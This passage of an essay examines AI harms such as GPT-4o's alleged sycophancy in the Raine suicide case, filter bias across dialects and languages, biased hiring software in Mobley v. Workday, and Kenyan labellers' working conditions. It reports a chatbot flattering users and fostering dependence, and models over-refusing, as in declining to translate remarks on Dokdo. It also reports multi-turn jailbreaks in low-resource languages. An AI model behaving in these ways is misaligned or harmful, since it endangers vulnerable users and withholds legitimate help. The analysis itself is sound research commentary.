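The plaintiffs reply that GPT-4o behaved as OpenAI designed it to, remembering personal details, writing like a sympathetic friend, flattering its users and being available all night. The law firm Edelson PC also points to changes in OpenAI's guidelines. In 2022 they required the model to refuse self-harm content. In May 2024, days before the release of GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed the model to let users feel heard and said it "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care. The lawyers call OpenAI's explanation about long conversations a distraction from these decisions, and allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange.

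The rule changes are weaker evidence of motive than the lawyers suggest. The 2022 rule, as they quote it, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not all discussion of it. Under the later rules, the model was still supposed to offer crisis resources, and the 2025 version forbade it to encourage or enable self-harm. A suicidal person may also have nobody else to talk to, which is a decent reason not to end the conversation. In an open letter that the complaint cites, clinicians proposed a middle course in which ChatGPT should immediately say that it isn't human and direct the user to someone they trust or a crisis line.

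Adam's growing use of ChatGPT after the February change isn't conclusive either, because someone whose condition is getting worse may well write more, whatever the rules.

Other evidence fits the plaintiffs' account better. According to The Decoder, a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions with real people" as competition for ChatGPT. OpenAI also admitted that GPT-4o had drifted towards replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". In October 2025, less than two months after the Raines sued, Altman announced that the company would relax its restrictions and bring back more of what people had liked about GPT-4o. He said the restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people with no mental health problems.

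Both explanations could be true. If raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, preference training will produce an agreeable chatbot even if no one intends to make users dependent. Better training can correct this, but only if the company measures dependence and accepts that some people may use the product less. In October 2025, after Adam's death, OpenAI said it was adding emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models. The lawsuits may bring out internal records that show whether it had knowingly put engagement first before then.

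The Raines' lawyers, who are among OpenAI's harshest critics, want the company to restore the flat refusal, which would mean more refusal training. They object to OpenAI's later measures partly because they see them as substitutes for that training.

### The four questions

Most of the people harmed were users, and several were minors, but bystanders can be victims too. In April 2026 a federal judge allowed a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself to proceed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The judge decided only whether the suit should wait for related state cases, not whether ChatGPT was to blame.

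The alleged harm came through ChatGPT's output, though often through the accumulation of messages more than any one of them.

A filter or a refusal could have withheld information about methods of self-harm, which might have mattered a great deal, but it could not have done much about users' dependence on ChatGPT or ChatGPT's flattery. Addressing these problems requires a system that follows the whole conversation, a model that does not encourage attachment, and sometimes another person who finds out in time to help.

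The families and the states have relied mostly on general laws about defective products and deceptive trade practices. These laws can cover both a product's design and its advertising, but the Raines could use them only after their son had died. Fifteen months later, they were still waiting for a decision on liability.

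## Filters across languages and communities

Adam Raine wrote to ChatGPT in English, the language in which developers have the most examples of harm. The same kinds of safeguard also have to handle messages in Hausa and Hindi, several dialects of English, and pictures of disabled people. When they do this badly, they may harm users by blocking harmless messages, or bystanders by letting through hateful messages or demeaning pictures that target them.

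### Harmless text that filters flag

Early versions of Perspective API, Google's tool for scoring how toxic a comment is, gave comments higher scores just for containing words like "Black", "Muslim" or "gay". François and colleagues trace this to the training data, where these words often appeared in abuse, so the classifier learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) collects other early findings. In 2019, Sap and colleagues showed that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive. Part of the error came from the people who labelled the training data. Labellers who were told which dialect a tweet was probably written in called fewer of these tweets offensive. In 2021, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran a widely used toxicity tool on the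 tweets of prominent American drag queens. Many of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because the tool could not tell playful insults within a community from real hostility.

Newer tests still find the problem, though not in every filter or dialect. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a toxicity model wrongly flagged African American English more often than standard English at every threshold, so changing the threshold would not close the gap. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each of 4,616 image-generator prompts, about half of them harmless, in five English dialects. One open-source filter flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. A request for a photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in standard American English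 and 0.69 in African American English, above the blocking threshold of 0.5.

The filter seems to have reacted to the dialect itself, not simply to unfamiliar text. When the researchers added enough typing errors to the standard prompts to make them about as unusual as the dialect versions, the false alarms hardly changed. However, the filter treated Indian English like standard English and flagged harmless prompts in Jamaican English less often.

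OpenAI's moderation tool made the opposite mistake in the same tests. It flagged almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught only 30.0% of the harmful ones in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. No native speaker checked the machine-written dialect, so the filters may perform differently with real users.

Some tools raise far fewer false alarms. A commercial text-safety system tested in *SITO* (2026) flagged only 1.3% of harmless English texts, although the testers had written them to resemble harmful ones. The rate for texts originally written in Ukrainian was 4.3%, but the samples were small, so the difference could be due to chance. The system also missed about one in nine harmful English texts.

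A filter can have a low false-alarm rate because it flags only text that contains an obvious bad word. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), the language model OLMo-2-7B, which rarely gave false alarms, let through a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Suppose two groups, speakers of standard English and speakers of African American English, each send 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts to the open-source filter that Kim, Choi and Kim tested, and the filter uses the same threshold for both. The first two rows of the table use the rates from their test. The other two rows compare English and Hindi in the same way, using rates from Sabadin and colleagues for Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model (a language model trained to judge whether text is safe).

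| Filter and group | False alarms per 1,000 harmless | Misses per 1,000 harmful | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-prompt filter, standard English | 156 | 284 | 78.0% |
| Image-prompt filter, African American English | 324 | 119 | 77.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, English | 262 | 86 | 82.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, Hindi in Latin letters | 199 | 771 | 51.5% |

The image-prompt filter is almost equally accurate for speakers of African American English and standard English, with 440 errors in one group and 443 in the other. A company that reported only accuracy would miss that speakers of African American English have more than twice as many harmless prompts blocked. Their dialect raises most scores, so the filter also catches more of their harmful prompts, as if this group faced a stricter threshold. Raising the threshold for everyone would unblock some of their harmless prompts, but it would let through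 even more harmful prompts in standard English.

In the Hindi case, the false-alarm rate is misleading. It is lower than for English, which makes Hindi speakers look better treated, but the model misses nine times as much hate in Hindi. Those misses mostly harm people who read Hindi. An overall average can also hide the problem. If 95% of the harmful messages were in English and 5% in Hindi, the miss rate for the whole collection would be about 12%, even though the model misses three-quarters of the hate in Hindi.

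Real traffic contains far less harmful text than this example, and Sabadin and colleagues chose difficult cases. They tested five openly available systems in 11 languages, using harmless texts that resemble hate, for instance by quoting it in order to object, and hateful texts without slurs or open insults. The crudest system, a list of offensive words, flagged 52.7% of the harmless English texts. In Arabic, which the list covered poorly, it flagged only 4.3% of the harmless texts and missed all the hate. Whether a language's speakers were silenced or left unprotected depended largely on how many of its words were on the list.

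More capable models were better at identifying hateful text in most languages, but not all. Sabadin and colleagues measured how reliably each model scored hateful texts above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Moving from a small guard model to a larger one of the same family raised the average from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. A third guard model, trained on both languages, did no better in either. Native speakers who judged the same texts scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi, so the task was possible.

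Two of the three authors work for a company that builds moderation systems, and the guard models were designed to judge requests to chatbots rather than hate speech. Both facts are reasons for some caution about the exact figures, but neither easily explains why the same models did so much better in English than in Hindi.

### Languages with little safety data

A likely cause of such gaps is a shortage of training examples. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) found 20 datasets that covered at least one of Hausa, Swahili and French. Because a dataset can be good in one language and poor in another, they assessed each language in each dataset separately, which gave seven entries for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French.

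The researchers then checked six types of harm: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. They found text originally written in French for four of the six, in Swahili for four and in Hausa for two. Neither African language had original material on self-harm or sexual content, and Hausa had no self-harm data at all, not even translations. People often talk about suicide indirectly, in idioms that a translation from English won't contain. A Hausa-speaking teenager in Adam Raine's position might therefore get even less protection from a safeguard than he did. French had gaps too, including no original data on misinformation, which Swahili had thanks to a project on Kenyan elections.

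The published totals overstate how much data is available. Four of the Swahili datasets draw on the same pool of tweets. One dataset's paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but its developers had released only 300. In another project, the developers used the same translation process for Hausa and Swahili and set a minimum quality score of 70. They released the policy documents in both languages, although the Swahili ones scored 93.3 and the Hausa ones only 66.4. A company that cites such a collection as evidence of safety in many languages may not know about these problems.

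The audit covers only three languages and counts only data that outsiders can find. AI companies may have better private collections, but some tests of finished models are consistent with the audit's findings. Faruna (2026), whose dataset is part of the audit, found that refusals fell from about 90% in English to about 40% in Hausa, though with only 14 test requests per language. According to Marx and Dunaiski (2026), recent commercial models now mostly withstand a single harmful request translated into a language with little training data. Developers seem to have fixed this weakness, which was the easiest to test, but in conversations of several turns the models still gave harmful replies 42% to 71% of the time, depending on the model and language.

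Failures of this kind have had serious consequences on social networks, where filters screen what people post. Sabadin and colleagues cite an assessment commissioned by Facebook, which concluded that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar.

### What a translated test misses in Korea

Developers who lack local data can translate an English safety test instead. In *KSAFE-MM*, Kim, An and colleagues (2026) did this with a well-known test that pairs questions with images, replacing foreign references with Korean ones where they could. Only 8% to 10% of the items had any cultural content to adapt. The rest were general questions, such as ones about bomb-making.

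So they built a second set from Korean material, starting with Korean online forums and a survey of 98 major social issues and arriving at 533 sensitive topics. One is the May 18 Uprising, the 1980 pro-democracy revolt in Gwangju. A model they tested linked the uprising to North Korea, a claim with no historical support. An English-speaking team would be unlikely to think to test for this, and the answer contains no slur or dangerous instruction that an ordinary filter might catch.

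The risk categories were mostly familiar, such as hate, violence and privacy, but the imported test lacked the Korean content of those categories. François and colleagues similarly say that risk lists in general are too abstract to capture what matters to a particular community. Changing the setting of an English question seems to add little, and finding the missing subjects probably matters more. When the Korean researchers changed the settings of English questions for one model, the share of harmful answers rose only from 37.4% to 40.1%.

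Local knowledge did not remove the trade-off between harmful answers and excessive refusals. Most of the questions in the Korean set were worded to get past safeguards. HyperCLOVA X THINK, from the Korean company Naver, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them, the lowest rate of the 12 models, but refused 51.0%. A.X-4.0-VL-Light, also Korean, refused 2.0% and gave harmful answers to 43.0%. Refusing a harmful request is usually right, but the models that refused most also tended to refuse harmless requests in a separate test. In one exchange, a model declined to translate public remarks about Dokdo, islands that South Korea controls and Japan claims, on the grounds that a translation might lead to international conflict. This would frustrate a Korean student or journalist without making anyone safer. AI models judged the answers and agreed with human judges 81% of the time, so small differences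 between the tested models mean little.

### Images that detectors call safe

A picture can demean someone without showing violence, sex or a hateful symbol. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) studied how image generators depict people who are blind or have low vision and people with dwarfism. Members of each community had written 400 prompts describing how they wanted to be shown in everyday life. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, ran each prompt through three image generators, producing 1,200 images per group.

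Existing detectors classed all of the images as safe, but five disability experts disagreed with that label for 32.2% of the images of blind people and 37.5% of those of people with dwarfism. Some images showed blind people with mechanical eyes or doing everyday activities in blindfolds. In others, adults with dwarfism looked like children or fantasy characters, and some women had beards. The generator sometimes left out the person with dwarfism altogether, which a detector can identify as a fault only if it also receives the user's prompt.

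With the researchers' written guidelines on what to look for, most existing models did worse than random guessing on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most of the harmful images and raises few false alarms. GPT-5 scored 0.00 both for images of blind people and for images of people with dwarfism. Two simple changes improved the results. Showing GPT-4o a few labelled examples raised its score for images of blind people from 0.35 to 0.50, and turning the guidelines into yes-or-no questions about each image raised its score for images of people with dwarfism from 0.19 to 0.78. Detectors for general harms score about 0.9.

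More training data helped the detector for images of people with dwarfism more than the one for images of blind people. With 600 examples, the first scored above 0.8, while the second barely improved. The experts also agreed with one another less about the images of blind people, so the harm in them may be harder to define as well as to detect.

Even a perfect detector would solve only part of the problem. The users in this study asked for ordinary pictures of people like themselves. If a filter blocks a third of the results, it keeps out insulting images but leaves blind users with fewer pictures than sighted users get. The system could discard a bad image and try again, but a generator that depicts blind people accurately would be better.

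### Would better filters be enough?

A defender of the narrow definition can reply that all this calls for better filters, not a new definition of "safety". Encouragement of suicide is harmful content in Hausa as much as in English. The strongest support for this reply comes from Kim, Choi and Kim, who retrained a filter on different mixtures of standard English and dialect. When they used only standard English, the filter's false-alarm rates for the dialects differed from the standard rate by 11.5 percentage points on average. With equal amounts of all six varieties, the difference disappeared, and even 1% of dialect text brought it below 0.2 points. The same AI model wrote the dialect text for both training and testing, which probably made the task easier than it would be with text from real speakers.

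The reply seems right about most of these failures. The narrow definition doesn't exclude speakers of Hausa or Hindi, and a broader one would not by itself supply the missing data. Collecting that data would still take money and native speakers, and companies have less reason to pay for this where they have fewer customers.

According to François and colleagues, adding filters slows responses, uses more memory (a particular problem on cheap phones) and requires more maintenance, since developers may have to retrain both the model and the filter as the material they handle changes. They add that a stock refusal can itself do harm if the system gives it selectively or in a high-risk situation. Most of the open filters they reviewed worked only in English. Xu and colleagues doubt that one detector can combine every community's guidelines, because what offends one group may be irrelevant to another.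 If each group needs its own detector, the drawbacks multiply.

A classifier can't settle who decides what counts as harm to a community, because it learns from labels that somebody has already chosen. Sap and colleagues found in 2022 that labellers with more racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. Guard models from different developers also disagree about what is unsafe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) tested three of them on 257,210 sentences that had passed four training-data filters. The strictest model flagged 10,800 as unsafe and the most lenient flagged 3,921.

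Asking native speakers is an improvement, but they don't always agree either. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, French annotators judged 55% of the supposedly harmless texts hateful. For the Microsoft study, disability experts drafted the guidelines and two advocacy organisations helped refine them. This gives the guidelines more authority than a company's own guess. But they also list confining people with dwarfism to entertainment roles as harmful, and an actor with dwarfism who wants a poster for a fantasy play might object to a filter that enforced this. Xu and colleagues leave open who should be allowed to change such rules, and whether communities should negotiate them rather than have them imposed. A filter on answers about Dokdo would raise the same problem between countries, since an answer that seems neutral in Tokyo may seem false in Seoul.

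A broad definition would not avoid this question, because anyone who promises to prevent all harm must also decide what harm is. Unequal filters are therefore a weak reason to change the definition, and a better reason not to call a product safe without specifying for whom. Sabadin and colleagues propose that developers publish both error rates for every language, the gap between the best- and worst-served languages, and who labelled the test cases. The tests would have to be fairly large. If a filter had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, testing it on 100 cases per language would produce an average gap of about nine percentage points between the best and the worst by chance alone.

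## Job applicants screened by software

The cases so far each involved a harmful picture, message or reply that someone could identify, even when a filter missed it. Software that screens job applicants may produce only a single word, such as "low", and a recruiter who sees that word beside a name may never open the application.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. According to his lawsuit, since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that take applications through Workday, which makes personnel software, and all of them turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

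### What the software does with an application

People who apply on an employer's website often end up on a Workday page, where they upload a CV and sometimes take a personality test. A feature called Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two more features in dispute. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might want to consider. Each employer chooses which features to turn on.

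Mobley alleges that the software also rejects people automatically, that it learned from biased data, and that people with depression tend to do worse on the personality tests. Judge Rita Lin summarises his evidence in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Hewlett Packard turned him down for a job much like the one he was doing there on contract. Another rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. That suggests no person read the application, but it doesn't show that AI made the decision. Ordinary software might have applied a simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting everyone without a certain certificate.

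A program could infer Mobley's race and age from his CV, which names his college and gives the year he graduated, 1995. Another plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argues that gaps in employment can similarly reveal an illness, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris.

### From one applicant to 15,000

Workday argued that the anti-discrimination laws did not apply to it because it only sells software. In July 2024 Lin ruled that the laws also cover an employer's agents, and that a vendor may be an agent if employers delegate to it the work of rejecting or advancing applicants. She contrasted Workday's tools, which by Mobley's account help choose applicants, with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drops everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not liable, because the program played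 no part in the choice.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, because Mobley had not alleged facts to support it. The remaining claim is disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. Mobley has to show a significant disparity, identify a practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity, but he doesn't have to prove intent. This standard suits a dispute about a statistical model, which can disadvantage a group even if nobody intends it to.

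The same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 2025) let other applicants join the age claim. It covers people aged 40 or over who had applied since September 2020 and whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that time, so hundreds of millions of people might qualify. Lin answered that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to leave them uninformed. She also held that the injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants who want the court to stop the practice needn't prove that they would have got the job.

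The standard at that stage is low, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 people have since joined the case. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin also let claims under California law proceed in June 2026 and refused Workday an early appeal in July. In September the plaintiffs asked her to certify class actions, and in November Workday asked her to deny certification and break up the age group. She has not decided whether the software discriminates.

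### How strong is the evidence?

BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports a Workday witness's figures for 2024 of more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, independently of the others, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get only rejections. With so many applicants, some would be rejected every time by chance, and more would if they applied for jobs with more competition. Mobley's record is a good reason to examine the software, but it can't show what caused the rejections.

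A Workday spokesperson, quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, said the tools look only at qualifications and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". In its November filings, Workday also says there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of the people who joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday also objects that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

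Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people join such a lawsuit after employers turn them down. Comparing the rejection rates of older and younger applicants, with the features on and off, would be more useful. The missing age data is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to check Workday's assurance that it tests its tools for harm to protected groups.

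### Identical CVs with different names

When data is missing, researchers can run field experiments in which they write applications that are alike except for the name and send them to employers. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) did this with 108 large American companies. The companies contacted applicants with distinctively white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names.

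Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates for entry-level jobs, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes to white names 2.12 percentage points more often than to Black names, which is about 212 fewer interviews for every 10,000 Black applicants. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

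In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the other direction when they asked about pay. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimate a salary. All five gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Both results can be right, because a model might be more likely to invite a woman and still suggest paying her less.

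The male and female versions also differed in their descriptions. Keita and colleagues used words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, as real references often do. In a test on 300 CVs with identical descriptions, only the name, title and pronouns differed. Three of four models still gave men higher salaries when playing an ordinary recruiter, but only one of four did when playing a senior expert, so some of the gap came from the wording.

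Other studies also disagree. In one that Keita and colleagues review, a GPT model scored about 361,000 CVs and gave women higher marks but Black men lower ones. In another, by Karvonen and Marks (2025), realistic details about the hiring process produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, and simple instructions to avoid bias did not remove them. None of these experiments tested Workday's software, which may work quite differently from a chatbot. But they show that a model's choice can depend on who the applicant seems to be, and that the direction of the bias varies with the model and the question.

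### Why a ranking passes every content filter

A filter for hate, sex or violence would not flag the word "no". Giving the filter the CV and the job posting would not help much, because "no" is also the correct answer for an applicant who can't do the job. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of the pairs that Gao and colleagues tested. The bias appears only in the other 1,396 pairs, where only the white candidate got a yes in 953 and only the Black candidate did in 443. To catch the bias in a single decision, a filter would need the answer for an otherwise identical applicant with a different name, which isn't available for real applicants.

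Longer outputs are hardly easier to filter. In the salary study, the models' explanations of their recommendations contained more words suggesting warmth and fewer suggesting drive or competence for the female versions. Each explanation might still be pleasant to read. A content filter can therefore be unable to catch the harm, because the damage comes from the decision that the output supports.

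A company could instead hide names from the model, but Mobley's college and graduation year would remain, and removing the college would remove one of his qualifications. Hiding names can also shift scores in unexpected ways. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named CVs with nameless ones and found that some models scored the named ones lower while others scored them higher.

Finding this kind of bias requires examining many decisions together. A developer can run matched CVs through the product before selling it, and an employer can compare how often the product selects people from different groups. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

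### Could a model decline to rank people?

Refusal training could help most against open discrimination. If an employer asks a chatbot to leave out everyone over 40, the model should decline, and honest employers lose nothing. But Mobley's remaining claim doesn't depend on any such request. Asking which applicants best match a job posting is legitimate, so refusals could prevent the alleged harm only if the model declined to rank people at all. Even that wouldn't affect a program that only calculates match scores, because employers don't converse with it.

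A blanket refusal would also leave employers with just as many applications to screen. Some would go back to keyword rules, and others to human recruiters, whose racial gap in the 2022 field experiment was larger than that of most of the newer models. The two settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but a refusal meant to protect Black applicants could leave some of them worse off. Applicants might wait longer for an answer, and they would lose features that can help them, such as a search that brings an old application back to a recruiter's attention. Unless the developer made an exception, the model might also refuse to tell applicants how well their own CVs fit a job.

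Training a model to judge people equally looks more promising than training it to refuse. OpenAI's models favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no clear gap in 2026. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in later training explain this, but they did not test that. They also consider a preference for Black applicants unfair, so by their standard reversing a bias does not fix it.

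### Equality law or a safety failure?

A defender of a narrow definition of safety can argue that biased screening is discrimination, which already has its own laws, courts and researchers. Britain took a similar position when it left bias out of its AI institute's remit. Lin applied decades-old statutes to screening software without needing to call it unsafe.

Equality law is also better prepared than safety engineering to judge outcomes for real applicants. When CVs are matched, the software should recommend each group at the same rate. Real applicants differ in experience and training, so even an accurate skills match may recommend fewer people from one group. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the job requires, a question that employment courts regularly consider but that falls outside a safety engineer's usual work. Treating every unfair outcome as a safety failure would also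 make it hard to explain why job loss from automation isn't one.

For the person rejected, biased screening looks a lot like any other defective product. They didn't choose the software and usually can't see their score, and the same fault can affect their applications to several employers. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so a flaw in it could affect far more people than one prejudiced recruiter could. Workday promises that testing confirms its tools "do not harm protected groups", which is close to a safety claim. The OECD's *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026) records the case in a monitor of AI incidents, although the summary is AI-generated and doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

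The safety view is attractive in practice because developers test for safety before release, whereas Mobley could sue only after he was rejected. But a rule against discrimination can also require testing, as New York's audits show.

Equality law seems the better place to decide which differences are unfair, and the developer should test for them whichever word it uses. A vendor can't reasonably offer good results from a content filter as evidence that applicants are safe from this harm.

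### The four questions

The people who may have been harmed are job applicants. They type their details into the software, but the employer uses the scores, so for this purpose the applicants are bystanders.

If the allegations are right, the harm came through the software's output, whose wording was harmless.

An ordinary content filter could not stop screening software from being biased against some job applicants. Refusal training could block an openly discriminatory instruction, but tests with matched CVs, which differ only in details such as the applicant's name, would have a better chance of finding a bias that nobody intended.

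Anti-discrimination law has been applied to vendors as well as employers, and since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. Applicants are also trying other laws, and in January 2026 some sued Eightfold AI, another hiring platform, under credit-reporting law, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*. The hearing on whether the applicants in Mobley's case can sue as a group is set for 9 March 2027, just over four years after he filed it.

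## The Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for ChatGPT's filter

People may have to read a great deal of vile material to build a filter that keeps others from seeing it. From November 2021, data workers at the outsourcing company Sama in Nairobi did some of this reading for OpenAI. They sorted passages about rape, murder and child abuse into categories so that a classifier could learn to recognise such text, and OpenAI later built the classifier into ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) made the arrangement public less than two months after the chatbot's launch.

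The harm these workers describe therefore happened before ChatGPT had any users, and it came from making the protection itself.

### Contracts, pay and daily load

Sama was based in San Francisco and employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India. It marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company that had helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, according to MobileSyrup. OpenAI paid $12.50 an hour for the work. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* puts that rate at six to nine times what the workers took home.

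Perrigo and Sama disagree about the workers' wage. Perrigo's investigation, which drew on payslips and is excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya* (2023), found take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while Sama said it was $1.46 to $3.74 after tax. BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) reports that most of the labellers received $170 a month and bonuses of up to $70, so an ordinary labeller who beat every target made $1.44 an hour. The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that OpenAI said it hadn't known how little of its fee reached the workers. Sama replied that the fee also covered costs such as infrastructure.

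The workers and Sama also disagree about the workload. Three workers said Sama expected them to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes. Sama said the number was 70, or about one every eight minutes. Over time, the passages grew from at most two sentences to five or six paragraphs, which might explain part of the difference.

Estimates of the number of workers range from about 36, in PC Gamer's *To make an AI chat bot behave*, to 51, the figure the workers later gave. They worked in three teams, on sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI's researchers chose the passages for them to label, some from the worst parts of the internet and some written by AI. One man, who had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of bestiality committed in front of a child, said, "That was torture."

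### Why the classifier needed readers

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI got the labelled examples used to train its moderation classifier. The main difficulty was that harmful text is rare. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, only 0.04% concerned self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. At that rate, someone would have to read about 2.5 million random prompts to find 1,000 about self-harm.

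OpenAI used the latest version of the classifier to choose what people should label next. It picked some passages at random, some that the classifier scored as probably harmful, and some with the most uncertain scores. For rare kinds of harm, this found up to 22 times as many harmful examples as random selection. The method saves a lot of labelling, but labellers read a much higher proportion of abusive text. Some of the passages sent to Nairobi came from other sources, but OpenAI had selected those too, for the same reason.

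The workers also had to read closely, because OpenAI's categories separate sexual content involving children from other illegal acts, both of these from ordinary erotica, and a hateful statement from a quotation of one. When OpenAI's checks suggested that a set of labels contained mistakes, staff audited some of the labels. If more than 30% of those were wrong, people relabelled the whole set.

Workers in Nairobi read and labelled large amounts of abusive text, which helped fairly directly to reduce how much of it ChatGPT's users saw. OpenAI confirmed that the workers contributed to the filter and said their work also helped remove toxic text from training data. According to Karen Hao, the Journal's reporter, ChatGPT became popular partly because people trusted it not to produce awful things.

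The link shows only that someone had to read such passages in 2021. It doesn't explain why the workers had to read them at that speed or for that wage, or why, according to the podcast, they didn't know at first that OpenAI was the client. Sama and OpenAI could have changed all these conditions without making the classifier worse.

### Counselling, and why the work stopped early

Sama provided "wellness" counsellors. All four workers Perrigo interviewed found the sessions unhelpful, and said they were rare because of pressure to be productive. Two said Sama's managers refused them individual sessions and offered only group ones. Mophat Okinyi, who labelled sexual content, told The Wall Street Journal that after he had spent eight hours reading such text, a counsellor would ask how his day had been. He grew distant from his wife and stepdaughter, and they left him.

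Sama denies giving workers too little support, according to Privacy International's *Kenyan content moderators sue over working conditions*. Sama also said that its leaders had not known of the psychological effects, and that workers could use prayer and meditation rooms. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. If both companies' statements are true, OpenAI chose the passages but left the workers' health to a contractor whose leaders didn't know about the psychological effects.

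Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early. Perrigo says it did so because the work was traumatic, while a Sama spokeswoman told the Journal it was because of a dispute with OpenAI over a related project. In that trial project, Sama's workers collected and labelled images for OpenAI, some of them illegal under American law, including images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication for the illegal images. The two explanations overlap, since the dispute was also about what Sama should ask its workers to look at.

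Richard Mathenge, a team leader, later said that when the work stopped, he and his colleagues lost their income while still dealing with serious trauma.

### OpenAI's labellers and Facebook's moderators

The press often confuses OpenAI's labellers with a much larger group of moderators whom Sama also employed in Nairobi. From 2019 to 2023, according to Tech-ish, the moderators reviewed graphic posts from Facebook and Meta's other services for all of Africa. They decided what should stay online, whereas the labellers produced training data for a classifier. The main lawsuits in Kenya concern the moderators.

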